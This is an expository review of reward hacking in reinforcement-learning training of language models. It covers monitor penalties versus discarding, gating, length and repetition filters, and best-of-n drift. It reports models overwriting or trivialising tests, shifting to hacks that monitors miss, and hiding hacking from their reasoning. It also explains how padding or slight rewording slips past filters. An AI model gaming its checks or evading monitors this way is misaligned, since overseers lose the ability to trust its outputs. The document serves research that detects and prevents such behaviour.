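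With perfect labels, the hacking rate was about 0% with the penalty and 0.9% with discarding. Models trained with either method also programmed better than models trained without the loophole, for reasons that remain unclear. With weaker monitors, the penalty prevented hacking more reliably than discarding did. Across accuracy levels, hacking rose above 20% in four runs with discarding and one with the penalty. With the probe, hacking emerged in one of the three runs with discarding and in none with the penalty. With the judge, which was right only about half the time during training, the penalty still gave some protection, but hacking emerged in two of the three runs with discarding.

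The advantage of discarding over penalizing was that it did less damage to coding ability, with the model solving about 2.3 percentage points more of the problems at the same monitor accuracy. When the monitor flags good code by mistake, a penalty teaches the policy to avoid such code, while discarding only wastes the sample.

Some hacking survived discarding even with perfect labels. The filter flagged a response only if it overwrote the function and failed the real tests. A correct solution that also overwrote the function kept its full reward, so overwriting could become more common. Discarding also did not directly discourage the flagged hacks, because a dropped sample is assigned no advantage.

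An imperfect monitor also requires a larger penalty. If its labels are 90% accurate, a hack earns 0.5 points nine times in ten and the full 3.5 otherwise, for an average of 0.8. An ordinary wrong answer earns 0.5, or 0.2 after allowing for false alarms. In one of the 2025 runs, hacking spread even though the monitor stayed accurate, because hacks still earned more than wrong answers. A penalty of 4 points would lower the average reward for a hack to −0.1.

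More generally, suppose a monitor flags a fraction q of hacks and a fraction f of honest attempts. If an unflagged hack earns L points more than an unflagged wrong answer, the penalty must exceed L/(q − f) for hacking to score worse on average than an honest attempt that fails. With L = 3, q = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the threshold is 3.75 points. If the monitor flags hacks no more often than honest attempts, no penalty is large enough.

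An honest attempt earns more than a hack if the policy can solve enough of the problems. Wong and colleagues estimate that, again with a 90% accurate monitor, an honest attempt earns about 1.25 points at a solve rate of 35%, compared with 0.8 for a hack. By the same arithmetic, hacking earns more only on problems that the policy solves less than 20% of the time. Easier problems also reduced hacking without any monitor. All the unmonitored runs hacked on the standard set of problems, where the untrained model could solve 20%, but only 60% of runs did on an easier set, where it could solve 49%.

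Discarding flagged samples can fail abruptly. In one of the 2025 runs, responses grew past 1,000 tokens, a length at which the judge was less accurate, and the judge began to flag nearly everything. The few samples left after discarding were almost all hacks that the judge had missed, and the update reinforced them strongly because the batch contained little else.

Penalties can fail by being too weak or too strong. In the later experiments, small or rarely applied penalties did not prevent hacking. When the penalty was proportional to the monitor's score and could reach twice the reward for passing the tests, 40% of runs ended up giving only incorrect answers. A penalty also creates an incentive to write hacks that the monitor misses. Wong and colleagues recommend discarding instead when the monitor is a probe. These results come from a single small model.

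### Groups in which every sample fails

When all samples in a group receive the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the group updates the policy only through the KL penalty, if there is one.

Gates make such groups more common. Suppose 10% of responses are correct and, independently, 10% pass the format check. A gate then rewards only 1% of responses. In a group of 16, the chance that every response gets zero reward is about 85%, compared with about 19% if only correctness counts. Verma warns that gating too strictly on a hard task can again leave the model with no reward to learn from.

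Even without a gate, such groups can dominate training on hard problems. When Verma trained a 32-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with eight attempts per problem, about 70% of the steps had a reward and a loss of exactly zero. Verma nearly stopped the run before noticing that the other steps averaged a healthy reward of 0.48.

Whether learning starts depends on how often the policy succeeds by chance. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, rewarded models only for producing a particular movie quotation. One model that initially produced it about 3.5% of the time made no progress for 40 steps, then learned the task. A smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned it. Partial credit for text close to the target can overcome this problem. Clay and colleagues conclude that a sufficiently detailed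 and accurate reward can teach behavior the original model almost never shows.

Giving failing outputs a fixed low reward also restores a signal, but the policy learns only to pass the filter, not to solve the problem. If three wrong answers pass the filter and a fourth fails it, rewards of 0, 0, 0 and −1 give advantages of +0.25 for the first three and −0.75 for the last. This can still be useful early in training, when correct answers get no reward because they rarely have the right format.

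*VeriGate* (2026) combines a verifier, which checks the final answer, with a process reward model, which scores the individual reasoning steps. It uses the step scores only for groups in which the verifier gives the policy nothing to learn from. When the process reward model supplied the whole reward, its scores rose quickly while the verifier's stayed nearly flat, a sign of reward hacking. With the restriction, the two rose more closely together.

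Another option is to add an imaginary sample with the top reward to each group, as *NGRPO* (2025) does. If the top reward is 1 and four responses all earn zero, the group's mean becomes 0.2 instead of 0, so each response gets an advantage of −0.2. The update makes all four less likely, which encourages exploration but doesn't indicate which other responses would be better.

Groups in which every answer is correct also have zero advantages, and some methods, including the GRPO variants NGRPO and DAPO, discard them. This shifts training toward harder problems, with longer responses and a lower average reward. Developers who compare training curves could mistake these changes for a worse policy, when the only difference is which groups are counted.

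### Truncated and overlong outputs

A length limit can also produce groups in which every response fails. In Verma's first attempt at training a model on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, every response hit the limit before finishing and failed, so the policy had nothing to learn from until Verma allowed longer responses.

When only some responses are too long, scoring them as failures biases training in the opposite direction from dropping them. Suppose a policy uses a short method half the time, which always finishes and is right in 20% of attempts. The other half of the time it uses a long method that would be right in 60% of attempts if they all finished, but 70% of them hit the length limit, regardless of whether they would have been right. If unfinished responses earn zero, the long method earns 0.18 on average and the short one 0.20. Training then favors the short method, even if the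 model will later have room to finish the long one.

Dropping the unfinished responses reverses this result. The long method now appears right 60% of the time, because only its finished attempts count, and training favors it heavily. But if the same length limit applies when the model is deployed, the policy has moved toward a method that usually fails to give an answer. A reward curve computed only from finished responses would not show this change, so developers who drop unfinished responses also need to track how many they drop.

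Some methods choose which responses to keep by comparing their lengths. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one called GFPO, which samples a larger group, keeps a fixed number of responses, and gives the rest an advantage of zero. It can keep either the shortest responses or those with the most reward per token. Keeping the shortest can discard every correct answer to a hard problem. If the two correct answers in a group of eight are also the two longest, the four shortest are all wrong and have the same reward.

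A penalty for excessive length is weakest per token on the longest responses under GRPO's usual loss, which averages over the tokens of each response. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that this averaging makes each token in a long response count for less than a token in a short one. With the same negative advantage, the loss pushes down each token in a 6,000-token response a tenth as strongly as each token in a 600-token response.

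## How reward hacks survive a hard filter

The case for hard filters rests on two claims. The first is that reward hacks have recognizable features, such as loops, padding or broken formatting, so a rule can exclude them. The second is that the proxy reward scores the remaining outputs correctly. If both claims are true, developers can optimize as hard as they like among the outputs that pass the filter and need not limit how far the policy moves from the reference model.

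If the proxy reward still overrates some outputs that pass the filter, optimization concentrates on those. In the four-response example, the fluent hack took over once the filter had removed the loop. If some hacks lack the features the rule checks for, the policy can learn those hacks instead.

### Passing the check without doing the task

IFTrain is a set of training prompts that combine ordinary requests with constraints a program can verify, such as a limit on repeated words. Its reward is 1 if a response meets every constraint and 1/256 otherwise, whether or not the response does what the user asked. In *LIFT*, Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026) used IFTrain to train a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO, and tested it every 10 steps on 200 responses to held-out prompts.

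By step 180, the reward had reached its maximum and the median answer had shrunk from 114 words to 28.5. By step 390, the median was 18 words, and 38% of responses had fewer than 30 words and scored at least 0.8. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution, with no word appearing more than four times. The model answered "China" and got full marks because a one-word answer cannot exceed the repetition limit.

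By step 180, the model had gained 16 points on IFBench, which also relies on programmatic checks, but had lost 1.8 and 0.8 points on two benchmarks that judge content as well. Those losses are small enough to be noise, so the shrinking answers are better evidence of reward hacking.

For comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained the same model on their own tasks, which ask for a document on a given topic. Most of the reward depends on whether a language-model judge finds that each section covers the required points. The median length stayed between 389 and 534 words, and no response with fewer than 30 words scored 0.8 or more. Requests for documents naturally produce longer text, but a version with prompts in IFTrain's style also trained without collapsing, although its topics still differed. However, the judge was lenient and accepted 45 of the 78 responses that people had rejected. A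 policy might therefore earn undeserved reward with longer text, and counting short, high-scoring responses would not detect this.

In the IFTrain runs the check was the entire reward, so they do not show what happens when the same check serves as a gate. With a gate, the answer "China" would pass and then receive the reward model's score, which would probably be low. The runs do show that nearly empty answers can pass the check and that reinforcement learning finds them quickly, so a gate depends on the reward model to give them low scores. IFTrain's creators, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), tried something similar, using a reward model to give a bonus or a penalty to responses that met the constraints. Goldstein and colleagues object that such a score measures general quality and does not separately test whether the response does the requested task, but they did not test this objection by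 training with such a score.

A reward for format alone can also rise without much improvement on the task. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a 2-billion-parameter model answering questions about charts under a format-only reward increased its reward 4.7-fold but its accuracy only 1.1-fold. When the reward also depended on the answer, accuracy rose more than four times as much per unit of extra reward.

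Leaving out the format check causes a different failure. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAR*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, translation and chat in three runs, each with a different reward model. The instructions for GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, required four hash signs before the final answer, while those for the harder Hendrycks-MATH problems required a box command. All three policies learned to put every answer in a box and scored 0% on GSM8K, where the untrained model had scored 32%.

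On Hendrycks-MATH, the same policies improved from 19.8% to 35.8%, 67.0% and 72.6%, the last of which was the best result of any method compared. They are unlikely to have lost the ability to do grade-school arithmetic, so the zeros probably measure format more than ability. A gate on the required marker would have prevented this failure, because a parser can detect the marker reliably.

### Hacks that move around the rule

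If the reward model overrates the same quantity that a rule limits, the highest-scoring outputs that pass lie right at the limit. Suppose the reference model's response lengths are exponentially distributed with a mean of 200 tokens, and the reward model adds 0.1 points per 100 tokens regardless of content. With a KL penalty at β = 0.1, the tilt multiplies a response's weight by e^0.01 for each extra token, while the reference probability falls by a factor of only e^0.005. Responses would therefore grow without limit.

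A cap of 500 tokens stops this growth, but within the cap the weight still rises with length. Responses of 400 to 500 tokens rise from 6% to 43% of the passing output, and the average length rises from 155 to 345 tokens. Without the KL penalty, every response would be exactly 500 tokens long. In real training runs reported in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, answers from ordinary PPO also lengthened toward the model's generation limit.

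A length cap has less of this effect if the reward does not favor length in the first place. *SIRI* (2025) gives a reward of 1 if a correct answer can be extracted from the first L tokens of a response, and 0 otherwise. Every correct response within the limit earns the same reward, so the reward does not directly favor longer ones, and it gives no incentive to shorten one that already fits.

A policy can get around a perplexity limit by padding its response with predictable text, because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a 200-token response contains 20 tokens of gibberish that the reward model overrates and 180 tokens of boilerplate. If the gibberish has a negative log-likelihood of 12 nats per token and the boilerplate 1.5, the average is 2.55 nats per token. That is a perplexity of about 13, so the response passes a limit of 20.

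Repetition limits have a similar gap. If a policy repeats a sentence but changes every fifth word, the copy shares no 5-gram with the original, so a filter that counts 5-grams misses the loop. A minimum length would have rejected "China", but not another IFTrain response that received full marks. The prompt asked for nested quotation marks and the answer to a counting problem, and the response was a list of numbers in nested quotation marks that ran past 400.

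In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how hacking shifts when a monitor detects only some of it. Their 8-billion-parameter model had to combine given integers into an expression that equals a target number. It returned both a solution and a test function, and received full reward if the solution passed that test. The model could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by deleting the check that each integer appears only once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor flagged every test that always passes but did not flag the other two hacks.

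After initial imitation training, 2.0% of the model's responses used a trivial test and 1.6% removed the constraint. Reinforcement learning without a monitor made trivial tests the most common behavior. When the researchers penalized responses that the monitor flagged, trivial tests disappeared, but the model removed the constraint in about 26% of responses. The size of the penalty made little difference. Developers who relied on the monitor could have concluded that the model had stopped hacking.

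A KL penalty would have done little to prevent this shift. Raising a behavior from 1.6% to 26% of responses requires only about 0.5 nats of divergence, so at β = 0.1 the penalty would subtract 0.05 points from the reward.

The same team trained a 135-million-parameter model in six toy environments to compare penalizing flagged responses with discarding them. In one environment, a correct answer earned 1 point, and on some questions each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite" added 0.1. The monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". With a penalty, the model learned to write "indeed" consistently. Averaged over the six environments, almost all the hacks that remained when flagged responses were discarded were also of kinds the monitor missed.

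Ward and colleagues deliberately chose environments in which penalties have this result, so their experiments do not show how often it happens in practice. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) add that a monitor that works well early in training may miss hacks that appear later.

Reward hacks can survive a hard filter partly because of how GRPO computes advantages. Suppose 80% of responses earn a reward of 1, most of them through a visible hack. A new, hidden hack that also earns 1 is 0.2 above the mean reward, and dividing by the standard deviation of 0.4 gives it an advantage of 0.5. If a filter sets the visible hack's reward to 0, so that only 20% of responses still earn 1, the hidden hack is 0.8 above the mean. The standard deviation is still 0.4, so the hidden hack's advantage rises to 2 and training reinforces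 it four times as strongly.

Ward and colleagues propose a remedy that leaves the rewards of flagged responses unchanged. They add two sets of neurons to the model and let flagged responses update only one set, which they delete after training. In the integer task, the model used trivial tests in up to 38% of its responses during training, but the unflagged hacks never spread. After the deletion, hacking of every kind fell almost to zero. The method often performs worse on the intended task than a penalty does, and it can fail if the deleted neurons do not also encode the unflagged hacks.

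Some hacks don't involve the quantity that a rule measures. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model explained decisions by citing the features behind them, and one version of the reward checked whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to cite more features than it needed, in one case eight when only three mattered. Word counts stayed ordinary, so a length rule would not have caught the padding. A limit on citations could catch it, but someone would first have to know to look for it.

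The training run may not reveal which passing responses are correct. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers a monitor that sees every prompt, response, verifier label and gradient from training but has no other information about which answers are correct. If two accounts of which passing responses are correct both fit the verifier's labels, training produces the same record under either account, so no analysis of that record can determine which is true. Finding hacks among the passing responses therefore requires outside evidence, such as a human review of those responses.

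### Clean data that still teaches hacking

Even a filter that catches every hack may leave the tendency to hack in place. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with several test cases, one of which was wrong. To pass them all, the model had to write a special case for the wrong test. A system prompt encouraged it to do so, and it hacked in 28% of its responses.

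The researchers then built a training set without hacks. They sampled ten responses per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language-model judge to remove remaining hacks. They also inspected the data by hand and found two or three the judge had missed. This left 146 examples. When they trained GPT-4o-mini on them without the encouraging prompt, it hacked significantly more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When they kept the prompt during training, it hacked less.

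The filter checked only the final code. The reasoning before the code mentioned the test cases in 50% of examples, included an intention to pass them in 32%, and identified one as wrong in 20%. In one example, the reasoning included the option of working around the incorrect test, but the final code was correct. A filter leaves the relative probabilities of passing outputs unchanged, so honest answers produced under a prompt that encourages hacking keep the reasoning typical of that prompt.

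Azarbal and colleagues did not train on the code alone, so they cannot be sure that the reasoning causes the effect. Among other OpenAI models, the same examples made GPT-4o hack more, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked often to begin with, hacked less after training. But in every model, training without the encouraging prompt led to more hacking than training with it. The experiment covers one coding task and a multiple-choice version of it, and the researchers do not believe this mechanism explains why leading models hack today. The mechanism matters most for developers who generate data under one prompt and train under another.

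Ward and colleagues tested perfect filtering on a larger scale. They removed every example that contained a hack from a set of other models' work on multi-step coding tasks, then trained a 32-billion-parameter model to imitate the rest. The trained model hacked in fewer than about 5% of 99 new tasks. When a prompt told it to subvert the task, it hacked in about 30%, the same as before training. Filtering kept the model from learning to hack from the data, but did not reduce its existing willingness to hack on request. The researchers acknowledge that this willingness is partly obedience. The result comes from one training run.

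Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small run in which training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent, but solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of reward hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

### Good outputs that fail the check

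Filters also reject good outputs. Under a KL penalty, a rare but excellent answer can become common if its reward is high enough, but if a perplexity or format rule rejects that answer, its share of outputs stays at zero regardless of its reward.

Rules that require every part of an output to be correct reject long outputs most often. If each part of a good document has a 1% chance of failing to parse, a document with 10 parts passes 90% of the time and one with 50 parts only 61%. Goldstein and colleagues lost topics this way when generating their benchmark, because their pipeline dropped a topic if any stage failed, for example when a model's reply contained no parseable code block. The pipeline lost 10% of test topics for tasks without an outline, 15% for those with short outlines and 34% for those with long ones. Losses were highest for the most complex documents, though some of the lost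 material was probably unusable.

It is less clear whether strict formats also make a model worse at the task itself. Goldstein and colleagues' benchmark offers indirect evidence, because it scored how well a model met the requirements for one section of a document as requirements were added to other sections. With each increase in the number of requirements, the section's score fell by 5.5% for GPT-5 nano, a small model, but by only 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 0.4% for Kimi K3. The added requirements concerned content as well as form, so format accounts for only part of the drop. The results suggest that extra constraints impair weak models much more than strong ones.

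In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a policy that earned its mathematics reward by matching the final number reached 95.3% on GSM8K. Part of its improvement probably came from learning the required answer marker, but this evidently did not prevent it from solving the problems.

Limits on length have a clearer drawback. Many methods penalize any response above a fixed threshold, such as 4,000 tokens, by either a constant amount or one that grows with the excess. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* reports that such penalties often lower performance. A hard problem may need a longer solution than the limit allows.

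### Why developers still use filters

Defenders of filters can accept all of this and still argue that an easily applied rule is worthwhile if it completely removes one known failure. In Ward and colleagues' integer task, the penalty on flagged responses eliminated trivial tests, whereas under a KL penalty every hack usually still appears in some responses.

Programs that check outputs also take little compute to run. Feng and colleagues used about 120 million tokens from paid models and more than 288 GPU hours for an 80-step training run with GPT-5 as the judge. Their own system, which writes programs to check mathematics and code and selects small reward models for tasks such as chat, used 23.7 million tokens and 72 GPU hours. The small reward models account for some of the savings.

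A KL penalty requires the reference model's probability for every token the policy generates, so developers have to run a second model during training. At two bytes per parameter, an 8-billion-parameter reference model takes up 16 gigabytes of memory. Filters on length, repetition and format don't need a reference model, though a perplexity filter needs some model's probabilities.

Rules are also easy to read and adjust. A developer can see which condition an output failed and change only that condition, whereas changing β affects every output. *SIRI* prefers a plain length cap to an adaptive length penalty partly because the best penalty weight may differ between length limits and because training with the cap was more efficient.

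A developer can read a rule and still not know when it has stopped working. The number of rejected outputs falls just as far whether the policy stops hacking or switches to a hack that the rule does not cover. To tell these cases apart, someone has to read a sample of the outputs that pass.

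## Filters and penalties in best-of-n and rejection-sampling pipelines

Best-of-n usually runs without a KL penalty because the number of samples already limits how far its outputs can move from the reference policy. Developers can filter the samples before choosing one. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning selects responses the same way but trains the model on them. Developers often repeat this process, and the repetition removes the limit.

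### The KL limit of best-of-n

For any response, let u be the fraction of the reference policy's outputs that score lower. Samples from the reference have values of u spread evenly between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns the sample with the largest u, which multiplies each response's probability by n·u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the returned responses. For the largest of n draws, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is

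log n + (n − 1) · (−1/n) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 1.4 nats at n = 10, 5.9 at n = 1,000 and 10.0 at n = 60,000.

Many papers, including one by Gao and colleagues, gave this formula as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, the reference gives one of two answers with equal probability, and the reward favors one of them. Even if best-of-n gives the favored answer every time, the divergence is only log 2, or 0.69 nats, however large n becomes. The formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ, where δ is the probability of the reference's most likely response. The formula is therefore nearly exact when the same response is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples, as with long free-form answers, but can be far off when the response is a multiple-choice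 letter.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives a different proof of the same limit and adds limits for other measures. The KL divergence can reach n − 1 − log n, or about 992 nats at n = 1,000, when the two distributions are swapped. Most of this comes from low-scoring responses that the reference often produces and best-of-n almost never returns. Best-of-n can therefore lose much of the reference's behavior even when the divergence in the usual direction is 5.9 nats.

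Best-of-n also never multiplies a response's probability by more than n, while the exponential tilt has no such cap because its factor grows with the reward. Best-of-n uses only the ranking, so raising every score to the eighth power, as Zhang and colleagues did to create heavy tails, would not change its output. The drawback is that a hack ranked first gets the full boost even if it leads by only 0.01 points. Such a small lead would have little effect under a KL penalty.

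In Gao and colleagues' fitted curves, the gold reward falls back to its starting value at four times the KL divergence of its peak for best-of-n and at about 7.4 times for reinforcement learning. But the same divergence can reflect different amounts of optimization in the two methods, because it grows with log n in best-of-n and grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps in reinforcement learning without a penalty. The methods looked more alike when the researchers compared them at equal proxy reward, though reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between proxy and gold reward and reached a higher gold peak. A KL budget taken from best-of-n experiments could therefore stop reinforcement learning much too early.

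Aouad and colleagues advise raising the KL budget with the logarithm of the number of comparisons used to train the reward model. In best-of-n, the divergence grows with log n, so doubling the comparisons at most doubles the useful n.

### What a filter adds

Suppose one in 10,000 responses from the reference model is a hack that outscores everything else. Best-of-n returns a hack whenever the n samples include at least one, which has probability 1 − (1 − 0.0001)^n. A filter that catches 99% of these hacks reduces their frequency to about one in a million.

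| n | KL limit (nats) | Hack returned, no filter | Hack returned, 99% filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.0% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 63.2% | 1.0% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.8% | 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 100% | 63.2% |

The filter lets developers use a hundred times as many samples at the same risk, but with enough samples, most of the selected responses will still contain the hack. The KL limit offers no protection at n = 60,000, because producing the hack in 99.8% of responses requires a KL divergence of only about 9.2 nats.

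The 99% figure also has to hold for the hacks that the reward model ranks highest. If developers measured it on known hacks, the filter may miss far more than 1% of the hacks that best-of-n selects.

### Filtering before ranking

Developers can filter all the samples and then rank those that pass, or rank first and check only the winner. Suppose 5% of responses are hacks that outscore every legitimate response but are always caught by the filter. With 16 samples, 56% of prompts have at least one hack. On those prompts, ranking first selects a hack, which the filter rejects, leaving no answer. Filtering first leaves an average of about 15 responses to rank. In a training pipeline, ranking first would also remove the most data on the prompts where hacks are common.

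Filtering before or after picking the best sample gives the same result when the filter is a threshold on the ranking score. *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs* (2026) samples several written rationales for a user's next choice and keeps the one that most improves a model's prediction of that choice, but only if it improves the prediction at all. If the best rationale doesn't improve the prediction, none of the others do, so filtering first would also reject them all.

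Filtering responses before ranking them is equivalent to ranking every failing response last, so the KL limit for n samples still applies as long as it is almost certain that at least one sample passes. The filter uses part of that limit. With 1,000 samples and a 10% pass rate, filtering accounts for 2.3 nats and leaves about 100 responses, and choosing the top-ranked one adds at most 3.6 nats.

A low pass rate reduces the effective n, which makes finding an excellent response less likely. Rejecting other responses doesn't remove the hacks that pass the filter, so the chance of returning one doesn't fall.

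*Zephyrus-R1* (2026), a report on models that answer weather questions by writing code, filters responses before ranking them. To pass the filter, a response must get full credit from an answer checker, call the required tool and end with a valid answer in the right format. The pipeline then keeps at most two responses per question, preferring fewer code errors, then fewer turns, then shorter text. Before this training, 31.7% of the 4-billion-parameter model's responses got full credit and used the required tool, compared with 55.0% for the 27-billion-parameter model. At those rates, eight samples would leave an average of 2.5 responses to rank for the smaller model and 4.4 for the larger one.

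The average does not show the large differences between prompts. The pipeline in *Reasoning Reranking with Semantic IDs as the Sole Item Representation* (2026) drew eight responses for each of 6,000 prompts, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model produced at least one acceptable response for only 32% of the prompts. The pipeline keeps the first response that passes, so for each prompt it samples from the filtered reference policy and adds no optimization pressure from ranking responses.

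### More samples, worse answers

The one-in-10,000 hack is a special case of a result by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measured the reward model's error, ε, as the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true reward over the reference policy's responses. They then asked how far best-of-n falls short of a good comparison policy in true reward. Leaving out constants, logarithms and the scale of the rewards, the shortfall is at most

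C/n + ε√n,

where C is larger when the reference seldom gives the comparison policy's answers. The first term reflects the chance of not sampling a good answer, which falls as n grows. The second comes from the cap on how much best-of-n can boost any response. Since no probability grows more than n-fold, the mean squared error over the returned responses is at most nε².

Huang and colleagues also proved that the second term is unavoidable in the worst case. For a given small error ε and number of samples n, they constructed a reference policy, proxy reward and true reward for which best-of-n falls short by at least about ε√n, up to logarithmic factors.

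In a simplified version, the proxy scores every response correctly except for a hack that appears on average once in n samples. The hack has a true reward of 0, the other responses have ε√n, and the proxy scores the hack just above them. The root-mean-square error is then about ε, and best-of-n returns the hack about 63% of the time. With ε = 0.01 and n = 2,500, the other responses have a true reward of 0.5 and the average loss is 0.32, even though the reward model looks very accurate on ordinary samples.

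Even with this result, responses to some prompts may not get worse as n grows. For example, reward errors do no harm if they leave the ranking of responses unchanged. But developers cannot tell from ε alone which case they face, and the best n may differ from prompt to prompt.

Even with the best n, the worst-case shortfall shrinks only as ε^(2/3), while the best possible method's shortfall is proportional to ε. At ε = 0.001, the two shortfalls are roughly 0.01 and 0.001, again ignoring constants. Best-of-n closes most of this gap if the comparison policy never gives any response much more often than the reference does, because a small n is then enough.

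In experiments on grade-school mathematics with a public reward model, Huang and colleagues saw accuracy rise above the reference policy's and then fall as n increased. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes this pattern as common, and cites evidence that combining several reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it. Huang and colleagues attribute the problem to the fact that increasing n helps find better answers but also weakens the only constraint on reward errors. Their pessimistic sampling algorithm controls the two effects separately.

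### Softened best-of-n

A simpler change is to choose one of the n samples at random, with probability proportional to e^(r/β), where r is the sample's proxy reward. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large one gives a random sample from the reference. As n grows with β fixed, the distribution of the chosen sample approaches the exponential tilt, so β plays the same role as in a KL penalty.

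Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, analyzed this method, using β for what is 1/β here. If rewards lie between 0 and R, they show that its KL divergence from the reference is at most

log(n / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−R/β))).

This limit never exceeds R/β, however large n becomes. With R = 1 and β = 0.25, it is 3.9 nats at n = 1,000 and 4.0 at n = 60,000, where ordinary best-of-n can reach 10.0.

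Suppose the one-in-10,000 hack scores 1 and every other response scores 0. At n = 60,000 and β = 0.25, softened best-of-n returns the hack about 0.5% of the time, compared with 99.8% for ordinary best-of-n. But if the hack scores 3, softened best-of-n returns it about 94% of the time. The protection therefore requires a limit on the reward, and a learned reward model may not have one.

Softening also weakens the preference for good responses. Aminian and colleagues find in their analysis that ordinary best-of-n is better if the proxy has no errors. They tested ordinary and softened best-of-n on a 1-billion-parameter model with prompts meant to elicit harmful answers, using a language-model judge in place of the true reward. With a weak reward model, performance declined at large n, and softening reduced the decline.

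Their bound on the loss from ordinary best-of-n does not grow with n, unlike Huang and colleagues'. It depends on the largest error for any single response, whereas Huang and colleagues average the error over ordinary samples. Both bounds can hold because the loss from a hack stops growing once best-of-n returns that hack every time, but by then the loss may be nearly as large as the whole range of the reward.

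### A rejection-sampling fine-tuning pipeline

Best-of-n needs n responses for every query, so developers often train the model to produce responses like the selected ones directly. Meta did this early on with Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models. In each round, Meta sampled several answers per prompt from the latest 70-billion-parameter model, kept the one with the highest learned reward, and trained both that model and the smaller ones on the kept answers. Early rounds used only the preceding model's samples, and some skills declined, such as writing rhymed poems. Meta then added the best samples from all earlier rounds, which largely fixed the problem.

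More recent pipelines often give rules a larger role. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) documents one for a 27-billion-parameter model that the researchers had converted to write individual bytes instead of tokens. After conversion, 46% of its answers contained a repeated 8-gram, compared with 6% for a commercial model. The researchers first trained it on examples that followed a style guide, then took these steps:

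1. They sampled four responses per prompt, each up to 8,192 bytes long. They switched off the safeguard that breaks loops during normal use, so that repetition would appear in the samples.
2. They marked a response as clean if it ended by itself, closed its reasoning section, had an 8-gram repetition rate of at most 0.03, repeated no whole sentence and scored at least 80 on a style check. They marked it as bad if it hit the length cap, had a repetition rate of at least 0.10 or repeated whole sentences at least twice.
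3. On logic problems, they preferred the correct response with the shortest reasoning.
4. They trained the model on clean responses.
5. They applied a form of direct preference optimization, pairing the clean response with the best style score against the most repetitive bad one.

The ranking used style and length, not a learned reward. Over three rounds, the researchers found that the filters and rankings could cause new problems. In the first round, when they skipped step 4, the share of bad samples fell from 11.9% to 7.7%, but accuracy on 300 grade-school math problems dropped from 97.7% to 80.7% and the average output tripled in length. When they trained on clean samples first, accuracy recovered to 92.7%.

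In the third round, only 0.2% of samples were bad. But 211 of the 252 answers with reasoning had fewer than 60 characters of it. The median was 28 characters, compared with 136 and 210 in the first two rounds. Most of the reduction in repetition came from the model hardly reasoning.

The researchers traced this to the preference for short responses, which systematically selected samples without reasoning. They then required the preferred response in each pair to have at least a quarter as much reasoning as the rejected one, and matched total lengths as closely as possible. A minimum reasoning length in step 2 would also have rejected these samples, but the researchers had not anticipated the problem.

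### Drift across rounds

The KL limit applies to one round of selection from a fixed model. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) explains that one round of training on best-of-n outputs makes a model only as good as best-of-n from the original, so developers repeat the process to improve it further. *BOND* (2024), which develops a method for training a model to match best-of-n, notes that best-of-n from a best-of-n policy equals best-of-n² from the original. After m rounds, the result is best-of-n^m, and the KL limit grows to nearly m log n.

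With n = 10, each round can move the model at most 1.4 nats from where that round started, but four rounds amount to best-of-10,000, which can move it up to 8.2 nats from the original model. The one-in-10,000 hack then grows from 0.1% of responses after the first round to 1.0%, 9.5% and 63.2% after the next three. Developers who measure divergence only from the previous round's model would miss most of this drift.

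A fixed filter delays the takeover. If it catches 99% of the hacks because it detects most of their forms, the first round leaves only the forms it cannot detect. Later rounds of filtering remove nothing, and the hack reaches 63.2% after six rounds instead of four. If a fresh check, such as an independent human review, caught 99% of the remaining hacks in each round, hacks would become about ten times rarer every round.

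In *BOND*'s summarization experiments, the reward levelled off when training toward the original model's best-of-4, best-of-8 or best-of-16 outputs, but kept rising over repeated rounds with n = 2 or n = 4. The repeated rounds had essentially the same trade-off between reward and divergence, but kept moving the policy away from the original model. In larger runs with Google's Gemma models, a KL penalty relative to a moving average of recent policies slowed this movement. Such a penalty does not limit the total divergence from the original model, because its reference also moves.

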